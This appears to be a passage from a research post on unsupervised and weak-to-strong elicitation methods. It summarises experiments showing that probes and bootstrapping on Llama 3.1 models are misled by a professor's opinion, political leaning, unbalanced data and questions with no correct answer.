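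They tested zero-shot prompts, random examples, bootstrapping and several kinds of probe. For the first problem, they showed Llama 3.1 8B two solutions to a GSM8K question, one right and one wrong, and added a distracting feature to one of them at random. In one version, they added a note to the prompt that a professor had given the same answer as that solution. In the others, they gave the solution extra punctuation or an unusual tense.

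| Added feature | Effect on most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | Accuracy fell by more than 10 points |
| Extra punctuation | Accuracy stayed within 5 points |
| Past or future tense | Accuracy stayed within 2 points |

A professor's opinion is usually good evidence, so it isn't surprising that it influences a model. Methods that look for consistency can't be used to detect that the opinion is worthless here, because labels that follow it are as coherent as mathematically correct ones, and perhaps easier to predict from each other.

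Real text can have the same effect without tampering. Canavan and colleagues used statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, labeled separately for accuracy and political leaning. They asked whether each statement was factually correct, and almost every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. The exceptions were methods that combined many probes, but those failed on another dataset. There, the researchers asked which comments were sexually explicit, and the resulting labels matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better.

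The second problem was an unbalanced training set. The task was to detect malicious sequences of computer commands, and Canavan and colleagues measured success by ROC AUC, where 0.5 is chance. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, every method trained on them scored 0.75 or less. A probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 with the 8B model.

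That probe used correct labels, though for a different and much easier task. Canavan and colleagues also used correct answers for the unsupervised probes, but only to choose which end of each probe's direction meant "true". Even so, the imbalance made some of them perform much worse.

The third problem was questions without a correct answer. The researchers mixed mathematical solutions with political opinions and checked whether each method was more confident about the mathematics. They measured this with a "relative confidence":

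relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(difference in means)²]

Var(G) is the variance of the model's scores for the mathematical solutions, and Var(P) is the variance for the political opinions. If a method produces confident scores for mathematics and uncertain ones for politics, the mathematics scores are widely spread and the politics scores are similar to each other, so the result is close to 1. If the two variances are equal, the result is 0.5.

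All the unsupervised methods scored below 0.6. If the two means are equal, a score of 0.6 corresponds to a variance only 1.5 times as large for mathematics as for politics. Some of these methods did well on the mathematics itself, with an ROC AUC above 0.8. Bootstrapping labelled all the politically liberal answers as correct, and some of the probes learned mainly to tell mathematics from politics.

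If a professor's opinion lowers the floor by 10 points, the same student score counts as a larger gain, and rightly so, because the model needs more help on that version of the task. Gains measured on clean datasets may therefore understate what supervision is worth on messier ones. But the student would face the same distractions, so its score might fall too.

### Whether weak labels would help on the same tests

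Canavan and colleagues didn't test any weak-to-strong methods or any methods that finetune the model, though they noted that the confidence losses used in weak-to-strong methods are similar to some of the techniques they did test. Their results therefore show that several unsupervised floors can fail, but not that a weak supervisor would do better.

Whether the student learns to follow the mathematics or the professor would probably depend on the supervisor's mistakes. In the version of GSM8K with the professor, the professor's opinion is right half the time. Suppose a supervisor ignores the professor and judges 65% of the solutions correctly. Its labels match the truth 65% of the time and the professor's opinion 50% of the time, so they reward the student more for following the mathematics than for agreeing with the professor.

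Now suppose the supervisor defers to the professor on half of the questions and judges the rest with 70% accuracy. Its labels are right 60% of the time but match the professor's answers 75% of the time. A student that fits the simplest explanation to those labels would learn to agree with the professor. If it always did, it would score 50%, worse than its supervisor and possibly worse than its own zero-shot score. Such a supervisor is plausible, since people often defer to experts.

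The confidence loss could help or hurt, depending on whether the student's own guesses follow the mathematics or the professor. Researchers could test this with Canavan and colleagues' datasets by training one weak supervisor on the versions with the professor and another on the versions without. Both supervisors would label the same misleading questions, and researchers would compare each student with a copy of the strong model trained on its own labels.
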